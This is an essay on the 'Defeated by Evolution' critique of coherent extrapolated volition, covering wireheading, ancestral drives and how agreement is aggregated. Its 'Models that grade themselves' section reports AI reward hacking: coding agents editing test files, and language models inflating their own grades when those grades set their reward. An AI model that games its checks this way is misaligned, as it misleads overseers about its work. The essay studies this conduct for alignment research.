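# Defeated by Evolution: when extrapolated human values reduce to ancestral drives

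## What the worry is and where it comes from

"Defeated by Evolution" is one way that a plan to make a very powerful AI serve humanity could go wrong. Under the plan, the AI would act on what people would want if they knew more and had thought for longer, which may differ a good deal from what they ask for today. The plan fails in this way if the AI concludes that people would want only what most other animals want: to eat, to stay alive and to have offspring. The AI would then shape the future around those wants, without regard for love, fairness, music or jokes.

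Diego Caleiro's *Troubles with CEV Part1* (2012) introduced the name "Defeated by Evolution". CEV stands for coherent extrapolated volition, a proposal that Eliezer Yudkowsky published in 2004 at the Singularity Institute, now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Caleiro objects to particular steps of that proposal.

### Why not simply obey requests

*Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky, 2004) begins with Fred, who wants a diamond that is in one of two closed boxes, A and B. He guesses that it is in A and asks a friend for that box, but the friend knows that it is in B. The friend might reasonably advise Fred to ask for B, open both boxes and let him look, hand him B, slip the diamond into A, or let him make his mistake so that he takes more care next time. But handing over A merely because Fred asked for it does not look like help.

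Yudkowsky gave four accounts of what would be wrong with giving Fred box A when the diamond is in box B. Fred would be disappointed when he opened the box. He would later wish he had chosen differently. He wanted "the box containing the diamond" all along, and asked for box A only because he guessed that the diamond was in it. And he would have chosen box B if he had known where the diamond was. All four accounts imply that he should get box B, which is why the case feels easy. In other cases they can conflict, since a person may end up happy with something he would have refused had he understood it. CEV builds mainly on the last account, about what Fred would choose if he knew more. Yudkowsky used the word *volition* for the sense in which Fred wants box B while asking for box A. A person's extrapolated volition is what they would want after specified improvements, such as knowing more and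 thinking longer.

With two boxes, the improvement is tiny. Yudkowsky then made Fred a hunter-gatherer who has never heard of computers and asked what Fred would want an AI's code to look like. Fred would need years of education before he could answer, he would have to face moral questions he does not yet know how to ask, and different possible Freds would write different code. But Fred already has some relevant wishes. He would not want anyone to build a machine that turns the solar system into paperclips, even though he does not know what a solar system or a paperclip is.

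There were two obvious alternatives to extrapolation, and Yudkowsky rejected both. One was to train an AI on some visible sign that people are content. He warned that an AI that learned to make humans smile might fill the solar system with tiny smiley faces. The other was to write down a short list of good principles. He pictured human motivation as a sum with one term for each of hundreds of drives. A list of ten principles would capture at most ten of those terms, and the AI would ignore the rest entirely. CEV was his way of keeping the whole sum without writing it out. Caleiro's objection is therefore awkward, because if it is right, CEV would impoverish human values in the same way Yudkowsky thought the lists would.

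People in the field still refer to the proposal. LessWrong, the forum where Caleiro also posted, has a reference page on it titled *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, last edited in April 2026. The page presents the proposal as a matter of what we want an AI to do rather than what we tell it to do.

### The definition, clause by clause

Yudkowsky stated CEV in one sentence, which he called poetic, and then explained it phrase by phrase. The sentence describes humanity's wish under a series of conditions. Half of the conditions are improvements to the people, and the rest cover what to do with the improved people's wishes.

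*If we knew more* is Fred and the boxes again: give him the fact that he lacks and see what he asks for.

*Thought faster* covers better thinking as well as quicker thinking. In Yudkowsky's example, someone plans to reach a banana with an elaborate system of ropes and sticks, but after another week of thought would see a simple way to do it with three ropes and a teddy bear. The extra thought changes the person's plan but not their wish for the banana. The definition also allows for more thinking to change the wishes themselves.

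The phrase *were more the people we wished we were* matters most for Caleiro's worry. Yudkowsky's Fred has decided to kill a man called Steve, and says he has to stop Steve from hurting others. In fact Fred hates Steve, and the rest is rationalisation. But Fred also believes that hatred never justifies killing, and he hopes to become someone who hates nobody. An extrapolated Fred with less hatred in him is horrified at the plan. Yudkowsky concluded that Fred's volition does not include killing Steve, even though Fred's decision does. He used the example to distinguish "human", meaning what we are, hatred included, from "humane", meaning what we, being human, wish we were. CEV has to capture both. Philosophers call the wish not to hate a second-order desire, a desire about one's own desires.

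The phrase *had grown up farther together* means that the extrapolation should account for how people change one another's minds, rather than treat each person in isolation. Yudkowsky wanted to include the social influences that make people nicer. He also allowed that people might judge some influences not worth extrapolating, such as the most appealing trash television.

The remaining conditions concern the output. *Where the extrapolation converges rather than diverges* means that the AI should keep options open and wait when humanity's course depends on choices it has not yet made. *Where our wishes cohere rather than interfere* restricts the AI to matters on which many people's extrapolated wishes strongly agree, with no strong disagreement. The strength and clarity of the wishes matter as well as the number of people who hold them. *Extrapolated as we wish that extrapolated* lets people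 decide which of their desires should count. For example, the procedure checks whether Fred wants a given desire included in his volition before it works out what his volition is. *Interpreted as we wish that interpreted* allows the procedure to rewrite or replace itself if the extrapolated people want that. Yudkowsky intended CEV as the AI's first task, a way of asking humanity what should come next, and did not expect humanity to use it forever.

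Yudkowsky proposed three measures of how far to trust an extrapolation. He called them ad hoc and expected to replace them. The example for these measures, and for most of what follows, is a thirty-year-old woman who takes the contraceptive pill.

*Spread* is unpredictability. Whether she will want a child at thirty-five may depend on whom she meets, and if nobody can compute that in advance, her extrapolated volition about children has a wide spread. *Muddle* is self-contradiction. If she would regret having a child and would equally regret not having one, no way of acting on her wishes would satisfy her. *Distance* is how hard it would be to explain the extrapolated wish to her as she is now, and how firm the steps leading to it were. She would accept a short-distance volition as soon as someone explained it, such as switching pills because of a side effect she hadn't known about. At medium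 distance, she would need long education and argument before the conclusion looked obvious. At long distance, she would find the wish incomprehensible.

These measures were supposed to make the AI cautious, and more cautious about acting than about refraining. Yudkowsky wrote that if our unimaginably distant future selves will probably prize cheesecake for reasons we cannot follow, that is a poor reason to fill present lives with cheesecake, but probably a good reason to stop people from destroying the cheesecakes that exist. If spread and muddle grow too large, the AI should call a programmer or shut down in an orderly way rather than guess.

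Yudkowsky hoped that extrapolating people's volition would bring out their humane side. He wrote that it seeks out the light in human nature, then added, "I think. I'm not sure about this part."

### The biological onion

Caleiro was sympathetic to CEV. The opening post of his *CEV Sequence* described the series as an attempt to strengthen Yudkowsky's text, and in *Topics to discuss CEV* he wrote that he had decided on the project while at the Singularity Institute. An archive page of LessWrong dates "Troubles with CEV Part 1" to 28 February 2012. Part 1 raises objections to coherence, extrapolation and volition in turn. The most relevant objection here, the Biological Onion, falls under coherence.

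The argument starts by comparing a person's volitions to an onion, with layers of beliefs and expectations. CEV depends on agreement between people, and people disagree in the outer layers. On Caleiro's reading, the procedure therefore strips off the layers that fail to cohere and looks for agreement further in. If the deeper layers of what people care about do not cohere either, the stripping continues until it reaches something everyone agrees on, which may be nothing more than biology. Caleiro's example was the set of people consisting of Yudkowsky, himself and al-Qaeda terrorists. He wrote that they have little in common, and that most of what they share sits in the "so called reptilian brain", a popular label for the evolutionarily older parts of the brain. The procedure might then return goals no richer than "Eat Survive Reproduce". A superintelligent AI would carry these out with great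 competence, and the result would be an exotic extrapolation of simple drives instead of the nice place to live that Yudkowsky had hoped for.

Contraception shows how this stripping would work. One person believes contraception is a sin. Another takes the pill because she wants to finish a doctorate. A third wants eight children to work the farm and would never consider using contraception. These positions rest on different values: obedience to God, learning, and the continuity of a household. Since the three disagree, the procedure discards their views on contraception, then the religion, scholarship and ideal of family life behind those views, because they don't agree on these either. All that remains is that they feel sexual desire and would want a child of theirs to live. An AI acting on only this would not wrong any of them by taking another's side, but it would have lost everything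 that made the question important to them.

Caleiro put this as a "what if" and did not estimate how likely it is. Two of the steps, the stripping and the disagreement, need more support than he offered. On the first, Yudkowsky did not write that the AI should keep stripping until it finds agreement, though his rules for measuring agreement may or may not have that effect anyway.

The first commenter on the post doubted that the extrapolated values of Caleiro and Al-Qaeda's recruits would have only the reptilian brain in common. CEV compares what people *would* want if they knew more and had grown up farther together, not what they want today. The commenter supposed that the recruits were often illiterate and poor, and therefore easily swayed by propaganda, so with more knowledge they would be unlikely to diverge that far from Caleiro. A second commenter answered that this was factually wrong,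 because terrorists tend to be better educated and wealthier than average, and Osama bin Laden was a multimillionaire. Caleiro replied that one had to consider the intensity of their religious belief.

The correction about education undermines the first reader's example but not the structural point. The clauses about knowing more and growing up together apply before anyone looks for agreement, so a list of present quarrels cannot show that the onion has to fall apart. The quarrels would have to outlast the extrapolation, and neither side produced evidence on whether they would. Caleiro guessed that deep religious conviction would survive, while his critic guessed that it would mostly disappear.

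### A narrow sense and a wide one

Caleiro used the name in two senses within the same paragraph. In the narrow sense, which covers the case just described, the extrapolation returns little more than ancestral drives, meaning motives that natural selection built, such as hunger, fear, sexual desire, care for kin and the wish for status. He also wrote that we are Defeated by Evolution if at any time the destiny of the Earth becomes "nothing more than darwinian evolution all over again", at any speed or level of complexity. This wider sense includes failures that don't involve extrapolation.

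The wide sense returns in Caleiro's *Troubles with CEV Part2* (2012), which discusses a *singleton*, a world order with one decision-making agency at the top. Caleiro thought one was needed soon because, without it, faster-growing agents would gradually take resources from more desirable ones until the latter died out, and humanity would be "Defeated by Evolution at the fastest level where evolution is occurring". The agents might be companies, institutions or machines. Competition causes this kind of defeat, so it could happen even if nobody's values had shrunk to eating and reproducing.

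Caleiro treated defeat in the narrow sense as an instance of defeat in the wide sense, but it is hard to see why it should be. An AI that had reduced human wishes to eating, surviving and reproducing, and that ruled without rivals, would provide food, safety and many children for as long as it lasted. That would be a defeat in the narrow sense, but not obviously in the wide one, because the AI would determine what happened instead of selection. An extrapolation that preserved every humane wish would be defeated only in the wide sense if the AI acting on it lost out to faster-growing competitors. The two failures have different causes and would need different remedies. A better way of finding agreement might prevent the reduction to drives, but it would do nothing about competitors.

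### What evolution "wants"

Caleiro described the narrow failure as one in which "what evolution wants" replaces what we want. The first commenter also found this phrase unclear, and suspected that Caleiro was conflating evolution with the more ancient drives. Caleiro agreed that it was a figure of speech for "our ancient drives", which matter for evolution but do not really matter to us.

In this exchange, "what evolution wants" could refer to at least three things. The first is inclusive fitness, which is how well an organism spreads copies of its genes, both through its own offspring and through relatives it helps. The second is ancestral drives, the motives people have because those motives once tended to spread genes. The third is values, which, in the sense Caleiro took from the philosopher David Lewis, are what people want to want.

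Contraception shows how inclusive fitness, ancestral drives and values differ. A woman on the pill is probably reducing her inclusive fitness, unless having more children would have greatly harmed her relatives' chances of reproducing. Her drives may conflict. The pill doesn't interfere with satisfying sexual desire, but a fondness for babies might be a reason to stop taking it, while a wish for comfort or status may be a reason to continue. Her values might be a plan for her life that she has thought about and stands by, with two children or none. An AI that maximised her inclusive fitness would take the pill away. One that served her ancestral drives might well supply it, along with plenty of food and praise. Only an AI that acted on her values would have a reason to care about her plan.

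The standard explanation for the gap between fitness and drives is that organisms are adaptation-executers, not fitness-maximizers, a phrase Yudkowsky took up from the evolutionary psychologists John Tooby and Leda Cosmides. An adaptation is a trait that spread because it helped its bearers leave descendants, and it can keep operating even when it no longer has that effect. Sexual desire led to children often enough for selection to favour it. People who use contraception still feel desire, because it doesn't depend on any calculation of fitness.

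Another reason not to treat fitness as evolution's goal is that fitness is a measure of how strongly circumstances favour a trait. Suppose a gene has two variants, and the first makes people somewhat keener to have children. Carriers of the first variant raise three children on average, and carriers of the second raise two. Each child has an even chance of inheriting a given copy from its parent, so a copy of the first variant leaves 1.5 copies in the next generation and a copy of the second leaves 1. Those numbers are the variants' fitnesses. If the variants start out equally common, the first makes up 60% of the total a generation later. Now suppose food becomes scarce and large families lose most of their children, so that carriers of the first variant raise only one on average while the others still raise two. The fitnesses become 0.5 and 1, and the first variant declines. Selection has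 favoured the wish for many children and then disfavoured it. The fitter variant spread both times, but only because fitness is defined by how well a variant spreads.

Something similar happened to the peppered moth in England. When industrial soot blackened the cities, dark moths spread because they were harder for birds to see. Pale moths came back when the air cleared.

A defender of the older way of talking can answer that each colour spread because it helped moths to survive and breed, so "survival and breeding" describes what selection favoured better than "dark" or "pale" does. We would call colour the target if a breeder who liked pale moths had picked the parents, but birds have no such preference. This seems a fair account of selection. It makes little difference to Caleiro's worry, though, because CEV starts from people's actual psychology, and whatever selection favoured, it did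 not give people the goal of maximising their inclusive fitness. Extrapolating from that psychology could return hunger, lust, parental love and envy, but hardly the spread of genes as a goal, unless people came to want that for its own sake.

The drives also don't amount to "reproduce", the third item on Caleiro's list. Reproduction is an outcome of several separate motives: wanting sex, wanting children, and wanting to look after the children one has. People have always weighed these against other concerns. Foragers, who have to carry their infants and feed their children well into their teens, have smaller families than farmers, who can put children to work. Some foragers kept their families small by harsh means long before modern contraception. Among the Ayoreo of Bolivia, Bugos and McCarthy recorded 141 births, of which 54 ended in infanticide. The pill made limiting births far easier,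 and birth rates in many countries have since fallen below replacement level. An AI that concluded humans are simply driven to reproduce would be wrong about their drives as well as their values.

The first commenter also argued that all our motives, refined or crude, are evolved drives that circumstances have elaborated. If so, the onion is a misleading picture, because there is no biological core with something non-biological wrapped around it. Someone who writes a doctorate may be drawing on curiosity and the wish for status, both of which selection built. This seems right about where motives come from, but Caleiro's reply had already based the distinction on endorsement. The drives he feared do not matter to us "in the sense of Want to Want", and we can want to want something whatever its origin. Some ancestral drives are therefore values too. Most parents love their children because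 of how selection shaped their ancestors, and most of them also want to go on loving them. If the residue contained parental love, we would lose less than if it contained only appetite.

Caleiro used his own version of Fred to make the point about endorsement. This Fred knows that the diamond comes from a region at war. He hates bloodshed and wishes he didn't want such diamonds, but he still wants this one. Caleiro argued that Fred's present wish and his extrapolated volition would both have him take box B, against his values. His conclusion that CEV takes no account of what people want to want is overstated, because Yudkowsky's clause about being more the people we wished we were covers it, as does his rule that Fred decides which of his own desires to include. Yudkowsky's own Fred, the one who hates Steve, has the same kind of conflict. But those provisions revise each person's wishes separately,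 before the AI compares them with anyone else's. The woman with the doctorate and the man who thinks the pill is a sin could each become the person they wished to be and still wish for different things.

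## How it differs from wireheading

The first commenter on *Troubles with CEV Part1* also suggested that the evolutionary failure was "probably something like wireheading". Wireheading is producing the internal signal of success directly instead of the things that the signal normally tracks. For example, a childless person who takes a drug to feel the satisfaction of having raised a child is wireheading. An AI that reduced people's wishes to ancestral drives would resemble one that wireheaded them, because both would supply something that people feel strongly drawn to and neglect nearly everything else they care about. But the first AI would supply real things, such as food, safety and babies, while the second would only produce a signal in the brain. A safeguard against false signals may therefore do nothing to prevent an endless supply of the real things.

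### Rats with a lever

Wireheading is named after wires implanted in the brains of rats. In the early 1950s, the psychologist James Olds was working with a rat that had an electrode in or near its hypothalamus, a deep part of the brain involved in hunger and sex. He sent a half-second pulse through the electrode each time the rat entered one corner of its enclosure. He recalled in *Pleasure Centers in the Brain* that the rat left the corner after the first pulse but came back, returned sooner after the second, and stayed after the third. He could soon lead it to any corner an observer picked.

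Olds and Milner (1954), in *Positive reinforcement produced by electrical stimulation of septal area and other regions*, let rats electrically stimulate their own brains by pressing a lever. Olds (1958), in *Self-Stimulation of the Brain*, reported that a rat in a small box presses a lever about 25 times in the first hour without any reward, and five or fewer times an hour afterwards. Rats with an electrode towards the back of the hypothalamus often pressed 5,000 times an hour. One rat pressed more than 2,000 times an hour for 26 hours, slept, and then resumed at the same rate.

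Other experiments made rats choose between the pulse and food. Some rats had a food lever for only 45 minutes a day, just long enough to eat what they needed to stay healthy. When the same box also offered brain stimulation, they almost stopped eating, and they would have starved if the experimenter had not stepped in. But the effect depended on where the electrode was. One rat with an electrode farther forward, in the septal area, seems to have had its fill of stimulation, because it pressed the lever 1,000 times when it had access for an hour a day and only 1,000 times when it had access for a full 24 hours.

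Lever-pressing shows only that a rat will work for the pulse, although Olds called these sites pleasure centres. Berridge (2018), in *Evolving Concepts of Emotion and Motivation*, separates "liking", the pleasure of getting a reward, from "wanting", a pull towards it that dopamine-related systems produce. He also separates "wanting" from what a person desires on consideration. The three usually go together, but not always. Berridge cites an experiment in which cocaine addicts worked for infusions too weak to give them any feeling they could report, and chose them over salt water. In *The central amygdala recruits mesocorticolimbic circuitry for pursuit of reward or pain* (2020), researchers used light to activate cells in the central amygdala, another deep part of the brain, whenever a rat met a rod that gave electric shocks. The rats kept going back to touch the rod and even nibble it, despite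 the shocks. So a wirehead need not be happy, because an AI that stimulated the wrong circuit would leave people craving something they did not enjoy.

### Models that grade themselves

In reinforcement learning, an AI system receives a number called reward after it acts, and training makes the actions that led to high reward more likely. Wireheading in such a system, also called reward tampering, means raising that number by interfering with how it is computed or observed. It is a special case of reward hacking, which means scoring well without doing what the designers intended. *EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025) reports explicit reward hacking by two commercial coding agents, OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code. The programming problems let the agents write the expected answers into a program or edit the test file. Editing the tests is closer to wireheading because it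 changes the measurement.

Africa and Ting (2026), in *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?*, studied a case where the model fully controlled the measurement. They trained two small language models, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, to classify film reviews as positive or negative, do single-digit arithmetic, and summarise news articles in one sentence. In one setup, an outside measure of the answer determined the reward. In another, the model also graded its own answer from 0 to 1, but the outside measure still determined the reward. In the last, the model's own grade was the reward. Each run lasted 500 rounds.

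When a model's own grade is its reward, giving itself a false top grade is provably always the better move. Suppose the best honest summary would get 0.2. A model that gives itself 1 instead gains 0.8 in that round and loses nothing later, since it can do the same in every future round. Llama's training on summaries largely matched this result. When its own grade was the reward, the reward climbed to about 0.95 while the measured quality of the summaries stayed at about 0.05. With outside grading, reward and quality were both about 0.20.

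Not all of the inflation was wireheading. Self-grades on summaries exceeded measured quality by about 0.92 when they set the reward, and by about 0.55 when they did not affect it. The prompts were the same, so the incentive accounts for the difference of about 0.37, and the rest looks like ordinary overconfidence. The models also did not always abandon the task, since Mistral still got about 75% of its sums right while inflating its grades. These are small models, and Africa and Ting gave them the simplest possible way to control their reward. The experiment is good evidence about what training does to a system that controls its own reward, but weak evidence about whether a more capable system would seek that control.

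### One wish, four outcomes

Suppose a woman who has taken the pill for years now wants a child, and a powerful AI tries to help her. Fitness, drives and values are different things, so the AI could interpret her wish in several ways.

It could try to make as many copies of her genes as possible. It would fertilise every egg it could get and hand the babies to surrogates and nurseries, and she might never meet them. This would satisfy neither her drives nor her plans. In an essay on wireheading, Tomasik (2014) described how someone trying to idealise a person's preferences might reach this outcome, by reasoning that more complex motives have helped organisms spread their genes more effectively, so perfected motives would spread them perfectly. He rejected this inference because idealising starts from the person's own motives, which do not include spreading genes. For the same reason, this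 outcome is not quite Defeated by Evolution in the narrow sense.

The narrow failure occurs when the AI supplies what the drive aims at, which is babies being born and held. It would see that a woman is delighted when she holds a newborn, and would make sure she kept having more. The babies would be real and her own, but she would lose the child who grows up and argues with her, the work she meant to go back to, and any say in when to stop having babies.

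An AI would be wireheading a woman if it used an electrode, a drug or a false memory to give her the feeling of having raised a child. She would have the warmth and the pride without the child, and she might be wrong about what had happened in her life.

Finally, the AI could help her towards the outcome she would endorse on reflection, which might be one child at thirty-seven, or two, or none. Even then, a woman who decides against children after long thought may still long for a baby, and an AI that respected her decision would not try to remove that longing. Her genes would also spread less than they might have. But she would have weighed these losses herself, which she would not have done in the other cases.

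### What happens to her descendants

Wireheading severely reduces an organism's chances of passing on its genes. Olds's rats were starving beside a food lever, and animals that starve to death cannot reproduce. Tomasik made the same point about addicts who care more about the next dose than about food, sex or power. He argued that if animals encountered such drugs often enough, selection would favour those that found them less rewarding.

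Real animals are rarely complete wireheads. Caring for young can compete with a drug, though not reliably. *Brain Reward Pathway Dysfunction in Maternal Depression and Addiction* describes rats that had learned to give themselves cocaine before pregnancy. They took more while pregnant and less after giving birth, probably because they were busy nursing and grooming their pups. The same review describes this as hard to reconcile with reports that drug use harms maternal care in humans.

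A wirehead would be sure to leave no descendants only if they wanted nothing but the signal and nobody intervened. A powerful AI could keep wireheads fed and breed from them. Still, the feeling itself does nothing for reproduction, whereas giving a woman a steady supply of her own babies does. The contrast is weaker with other drives. Lust, hunger and the wish for status are proxies for fitness, and an AI might satisfy them in a world with very few births.

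Tomasik reported a friend's suggestion that society as a whole is drifting towards wireheading, with junk food, video games and sex with birth control among the examples. The suggestion makes sense if success means spreading genes. But a couple who used birth control would find the label odd, because they wanted sex and had it, and nothing about it was fake. An AI that gave people unlimited real sex, and no room for anything else, would be wireheading them by the genetic standard but not by their own. Caleiro would still rightly call them Defeated by Evolution.

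### Why the remedies differ

One safeguard against wireheading is to judge a plan by the goals a person has before carrying it out. Tomasik imagined a parent who gives full weight to her own happiness and half weight to that of each of her two children. If all three are at 10, her total is 10 + 5 + 5 = 20. A machine would convince her that the whole family is perfectly happy. It would raise her own happiness to 15, but she could no longer look after the children, and their happiness would fall to 0. By her present goals the machine is worth 15, so she should refuse it, even though she would have no complaints once inside. The argument works only if the pleasure the machine can provide is limited. If it could raise her happiness to 30, the total would be 30 and she should get in.

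Tim Freeman proposed a related safeguard for an AI that serves other people. His *Using Compassion and Respect to Motivate an Artificial Intelligence*, discussed online by 2007, sets out an algorithm for inferring what people want from their behavior. Caleiro quoted its answer to wireheading in *Troubles with CEV Part2*. The AI first works out how a person's satisfaction depends on the world as she believes it to be, then applies that function to the world as the AI believes it to be. If a woman's satisfaction is 10 when she has a living child and 0 when she does not, a false memory of a living child would raise her satisfaction to 10. But the AI knows that there is no child, so it scores the outcome at 0 and has no reason to deceive her.

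Now suppose the AI has inferred that her satisfaction rises by 1 with every baby she holds, and it brings her a hundred babies. She and the AI both correctly believe that there are a hundred babies, so Freeman's rule gives a score of 100. The rule corrects the picture of the world to which the AI applies her wishes, but here the mistake is in the wishes.

The rule does not stop every kind of wireheading either. An AI that inferred a rat's goals from its lever-pressing would conclude that the rat prefers the pulse to food. Because the pulse is real, the AI's model of the world would give it no reason to withhold the pulse. This is a problem because behaviour reveals what Berridge calls "wanting", which may have little to do with what the animal likes, or with what a person would choose on consideration.

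Freeman's proposal may help against the failure Caleiro describes because it works from people's present desires without extrapolating them. In *AI Motivated by Compassion and Respect*, Peter (2007) objected that the proposal favours people's current intuitions about subgoals when it could trust the AI to find better routes to their primary goals. But if a woman currently wants one child and a career, keeping to those wishes gives her some protection against an AI that would replace them with what it identifies as her primary goal.

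Another possible patch is to cap how much any one drive can count. Metoyer (2026), in *Satisfied, Not Solving*, tested a capped reward in a simple simulation where an agent had to pick up a key, unlock a door and reach a goal. The agent had three artificial needs: to see new views, to grasp things and to open doors. The needs grew over time, and relieving them earned reward, up to a total of 0.75 per attempt. Metoyer then added a button that reset all the needs to zero. Agents learned the task in 71 of 80 runs without the button but in only 2 of 80 with it, even though the cap limited the reward from wireheading. In every layout he checked, an agent could earn more than 1.4 by pressing the button once or twice and then reaching the goal, compared with at most 0.75 from relieving its needs alone. A penalty of 0.1 per press fixed the learning failure in every run where he tried it.

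Some agents without a button repeatedly dropped the key and picked it up again, because each pick-up relieved the need to grasp. Metoyer calls this farming and distinguishes it from wireheading because the key and the grasping are real. A penalty for pressing the button would not prevent farming, but rewarding only the first pick-up would. Metoyer made no claim about evolved drives, but an AI that delivers baby after baby has the same structure as an agent that keeps picking up a key. To prevent this, the designers would have to change what counts as success, either by including a point at which she has enough children or by keeping the other wishes that compete with having more.

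### What the two failures share

The commenter was right that in both failures, one part of the motivational system displaces the rest. In Olds's rats, the pulse displaced eating. The agents that farmed the key kept relieving one need while the other two rose to their maximum. Nine of these agents averaged about −0.94 on the reward that had trained them, although every layout offered a route to the goal worth at least 0.96. In the central amygdala experiments, rats that received the stimulation whenever they earned sugar pursued only sugar and ignored cocaine, and rats that received it with cocaine did the reverse. Although the stimulation was artificial, the sugar was real, so a real object can also displace everything else if the push toward it is strong enough.

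The two outcomes differ in what remains afterwards. Another commenter thought Caleiro's outcome would still be better than "true orgasmium", meaning matter arranged to do nothing except feel pleasure. That seems right, at least where the babies are real, because a world with real children contains people who might come to want something more. Caleiro answered that we could do better if we took the problem into account, and doubted that blind, faster evolution would be what anyone wanted most.

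The same extrapolation could end in either failure. Suppose the AI finds that the woman who wants to finish her doctorate, the man who thinks the pill is a sin, and the woman who wants eight children for the farm agree only that each would be glad to hold a healthy child of their own. Holding the child and feeling glad go together so regularly that the AI might not be able to tell from behaviour alone which one matters. If it settles on holding the child, it will fill their homes with babies, but if it settles on the gladness, it can stimulate their brains instead. A cruder measure would be even worse. Caleiro imagined an AI that valued individuals who rated themselves ten on a "happiometer", and that filled the universe with particles vibrating just enough to report a ten.

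Freeman's rule could help settle the matter, provided the AI treats the gladness as a response to having a child rather than as what the person wants. The AI would then have to provide real children. This would avoid wireheading, but the AI would still fail in the way Caleiro describes, leaving out the doctorate, the faith and the farm.

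## How requiring agreement can leave only basic drives

Caleiro's onion argument treats coherence as a filter that keeps the wishes people share and removes those they dispute. Whether only ancestral drives remain depends on both what people want and how the AI measures agreement. An example with invented numbers shows how each matters.

Three people score six things from −10 (what they most want to prevent) to 10 (what they most want). One is a believer who wants religious law for everybody, one is an artist who wants no restrictions on art, and one is a conservationist who wants wilderness to take priority over building. The AI adds their scores together.

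| | Believer | Artist | Conservationist | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Religious law for all | 9 | −5 | −4 | 0 |
| Unrestricted art | −6 | 9 | −3 | 0 |
| Wilderness over building | −5 | −4 | 9 | 0 |
| Safety and food | 6 | 6 | 6 | 18 |
| Children | 4 | 5 | 4 | 13 |
| Status | 5 | 4 | 5 | 14 |

Each person's strongest wish is cultural, but the other two people's dislike cancels it out. Nobody cares about safety and food as much as about their own cause, but nobody objects to them either. An AI that divided its efforts in proportion to these sums would provide food, safety, children and status, and do nothing for law, art or wilderness. This is the narrow failure, and it happens even though nobody's strongest wish is a drive. I chose the numbers so that the cultural sums are exactly zero, but something similar happens whenever people's strongest wishes oppose one another and their weaker ones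 don't.

The group's ranking also differs from every member's. All three people put a cultural value first, while the group's ranking puts all the cultural values last. Yudkowsky accepted that a solution good enough for humanity as a whole may not match any individual's best decision. He guessed that people would want CEV to give civilisation emergency first aid and leave the rest of the future to them. The mismatch matters little for first aid, since all three people would want food in a famine, but it matters a great deal if the AI treats the group's ranking as a complete account of what they want.

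### Other ways of measuring agreement

A stricter test than adding the scores is to keep only what everybody wants, the intersection of their wishes. Here it leaves the same three drives. The two tests can give different results when opposition is mild. If the artist's score for religious law rose from −5 to −1, the sum would be 4 and the law would pass the adding test, but it would still fail the stricter test because two people object.

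The intersection shrinks quickly as more people are included. Suppose each person has a 1% chance of objecting to something, independently of everyone else. The chance that nobody objects is 97% with three people, about 37% with a hundred, and about 0.004% with a thousand. People object to basic drives too, since some think that nobody should have children and others despise the pursuit of status. Across billions of people, a strict intersection would probably be empty, which is a different failure from the one Caleiro describes. His result requires a test loose enough to keep having children as a shared value despite some objections, but strict enough to exclude religious law because some people object to it.

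The choice of rule can decide whether the group counts as for or against something. *Decentralized Value Systems Agreements* (2026) describes an earlier method that looks for the single set of values closest to everyone's, with a parameter *p* that sets how closeness is measured, from utilitarian (*p* = 1) to egalitarian (*p* = ∞). Applied to one row of the table at a time, the utilitarian setting picks the middle score, which minimises the total distance. The egalitarian setting picks the point halfway between the highest and lowest scores, which minimises the largest distance. Religious law gets −4 under the utilitarian setting and 2 under the egalitarian one, art gets −3 and 1.5, and wilderness gets −4 and 2. Safety and food get 6 under both. *Understanding the Process of Human-AI Value Alignment* (2025) treats aggregation as a value-laden choice because different methods will probably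 favour different people and different values. In this example, though, the drives rank highest under every rule so far.

The basic drives score higher than culture partly because of how the table describes them. The believer wants status for himself and the artist wants it for herself, and the AI counts this as agreement, even though raising one person's status may lower another's. But the table describes the believer's religion as something he wants for everybody. If the AI instead asked how much each person wanted to live by their own convictions, all three might answer 9, for a total of 27.

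Suppose each cultural wish covers only the person's own community. The believer might give religious law there a 7, a little less than before because he would have liked everyone to follow it. The artist gives it −1 and the conservationist 0, so the sum is 6. Art in the artist's community might get −2 from the believer, 9 from the artist and 0 from the conservationist. Wilderness around the conservationist's community might get 0, −1 and 8 in the same order, so each of these wishes sums to 7. All three wishes would now pass the filter, although an AI that put everything into the wish with the highest total would still choose food.

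A commenter on Stuart Armstrong's *CEV: coherence versus extrapolation* proposed something similar, with a separate extrapolated volition for each community. Another comment relayed the worry that this would make the division into communities permanent, even if people later learned something that made them want to escape it. Yudkowsky had a similar reason for not starting with separate individual volitions. A collective procedure can give individuals control over their own lives, but separate individual procedures cannot redesign the rules between them. Dividing people by community also creates a problem for those who did not choose theirs, such as a child born among the believers who might want to paint.

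Bargaining could have much the same effect, because each person would concentrate on what they care about most. Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, a later account of the proposal, refers to Nick Bostrom's "parliamentary model", in which each party can use much of its limited influence on one decision. A few people who strongly oppose cruelty to animals could prevail over a majority that cares little about the issue. The artist could likewise use most of her influence on art.

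But the result depends on what happens if the bargaining fails. In a note added in 2023, Yudkowsky credits Thomas Cederborg with observing that a random choice of dictator is a dangerous fallback. Suppose 1% of people would like to create a hell for everyone else, and this hell would be 100 times as bad as the best future would be good. If the best future is worth 1, choosing a dictator at random carries a 1% chance of −100, an expected loss of 1, which is enough to cancel the whole value of the best future. The 1% could therefore demand almost anything in return for not creating the hell.

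### Reflection before adding

The table may also be unfair to CEV, which extrapolates people's wishes before comparing them. Suppose the believer gives unrestricted art −6 because he wrongly thinks it makes young people violent. Once he learns that it doesn't, he gives it −1 because he still finds some of it distasteful. The sum for art becomes −1 + 9 − 3 = 5, and art passes the filter. Yudkowsky expected many disagreements to shrink like this. Some come from different guesses about facts, others from poor reasoning or impulses people would rather not have.

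*Societal and technological progress as sewing an ever-growing, ever-changing, patchy, and polychrome quilt* (2025) criticises CEV for treating even profound disagreements about values as errors. The believer may think that artists should not depict certain things at all, an objection that has nothing to do with violence. If so, knowing more about young people would leave his score at −6.

Armstrong thought extrapolation would make agreement harder. He pointed out that a fundamentalist Christian, a Marxist and a libertarian may behave much alike in everyday life but differ more in how they vote and give to charity. They would differ most in what they did with complete power over the universe, when one person's paradise would be hell for the others. He therefore suggested finding what people agree on first and extrapolating afterwards. In the example, longer thought might convince the conservationist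 that art distracts people from nature and lower his score from −3 to −9. The sum would then be −1, even with the believer's error corrected.

One reply to Armstrong was that the AI would have people imagine specific situations they might really experience, which would leave little room for abstract ideology. That might help with someone who has never pictured living in his ideal society, but it would help less with a believer who already lives under religious law and likes it.

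### What the AI does when people disagree

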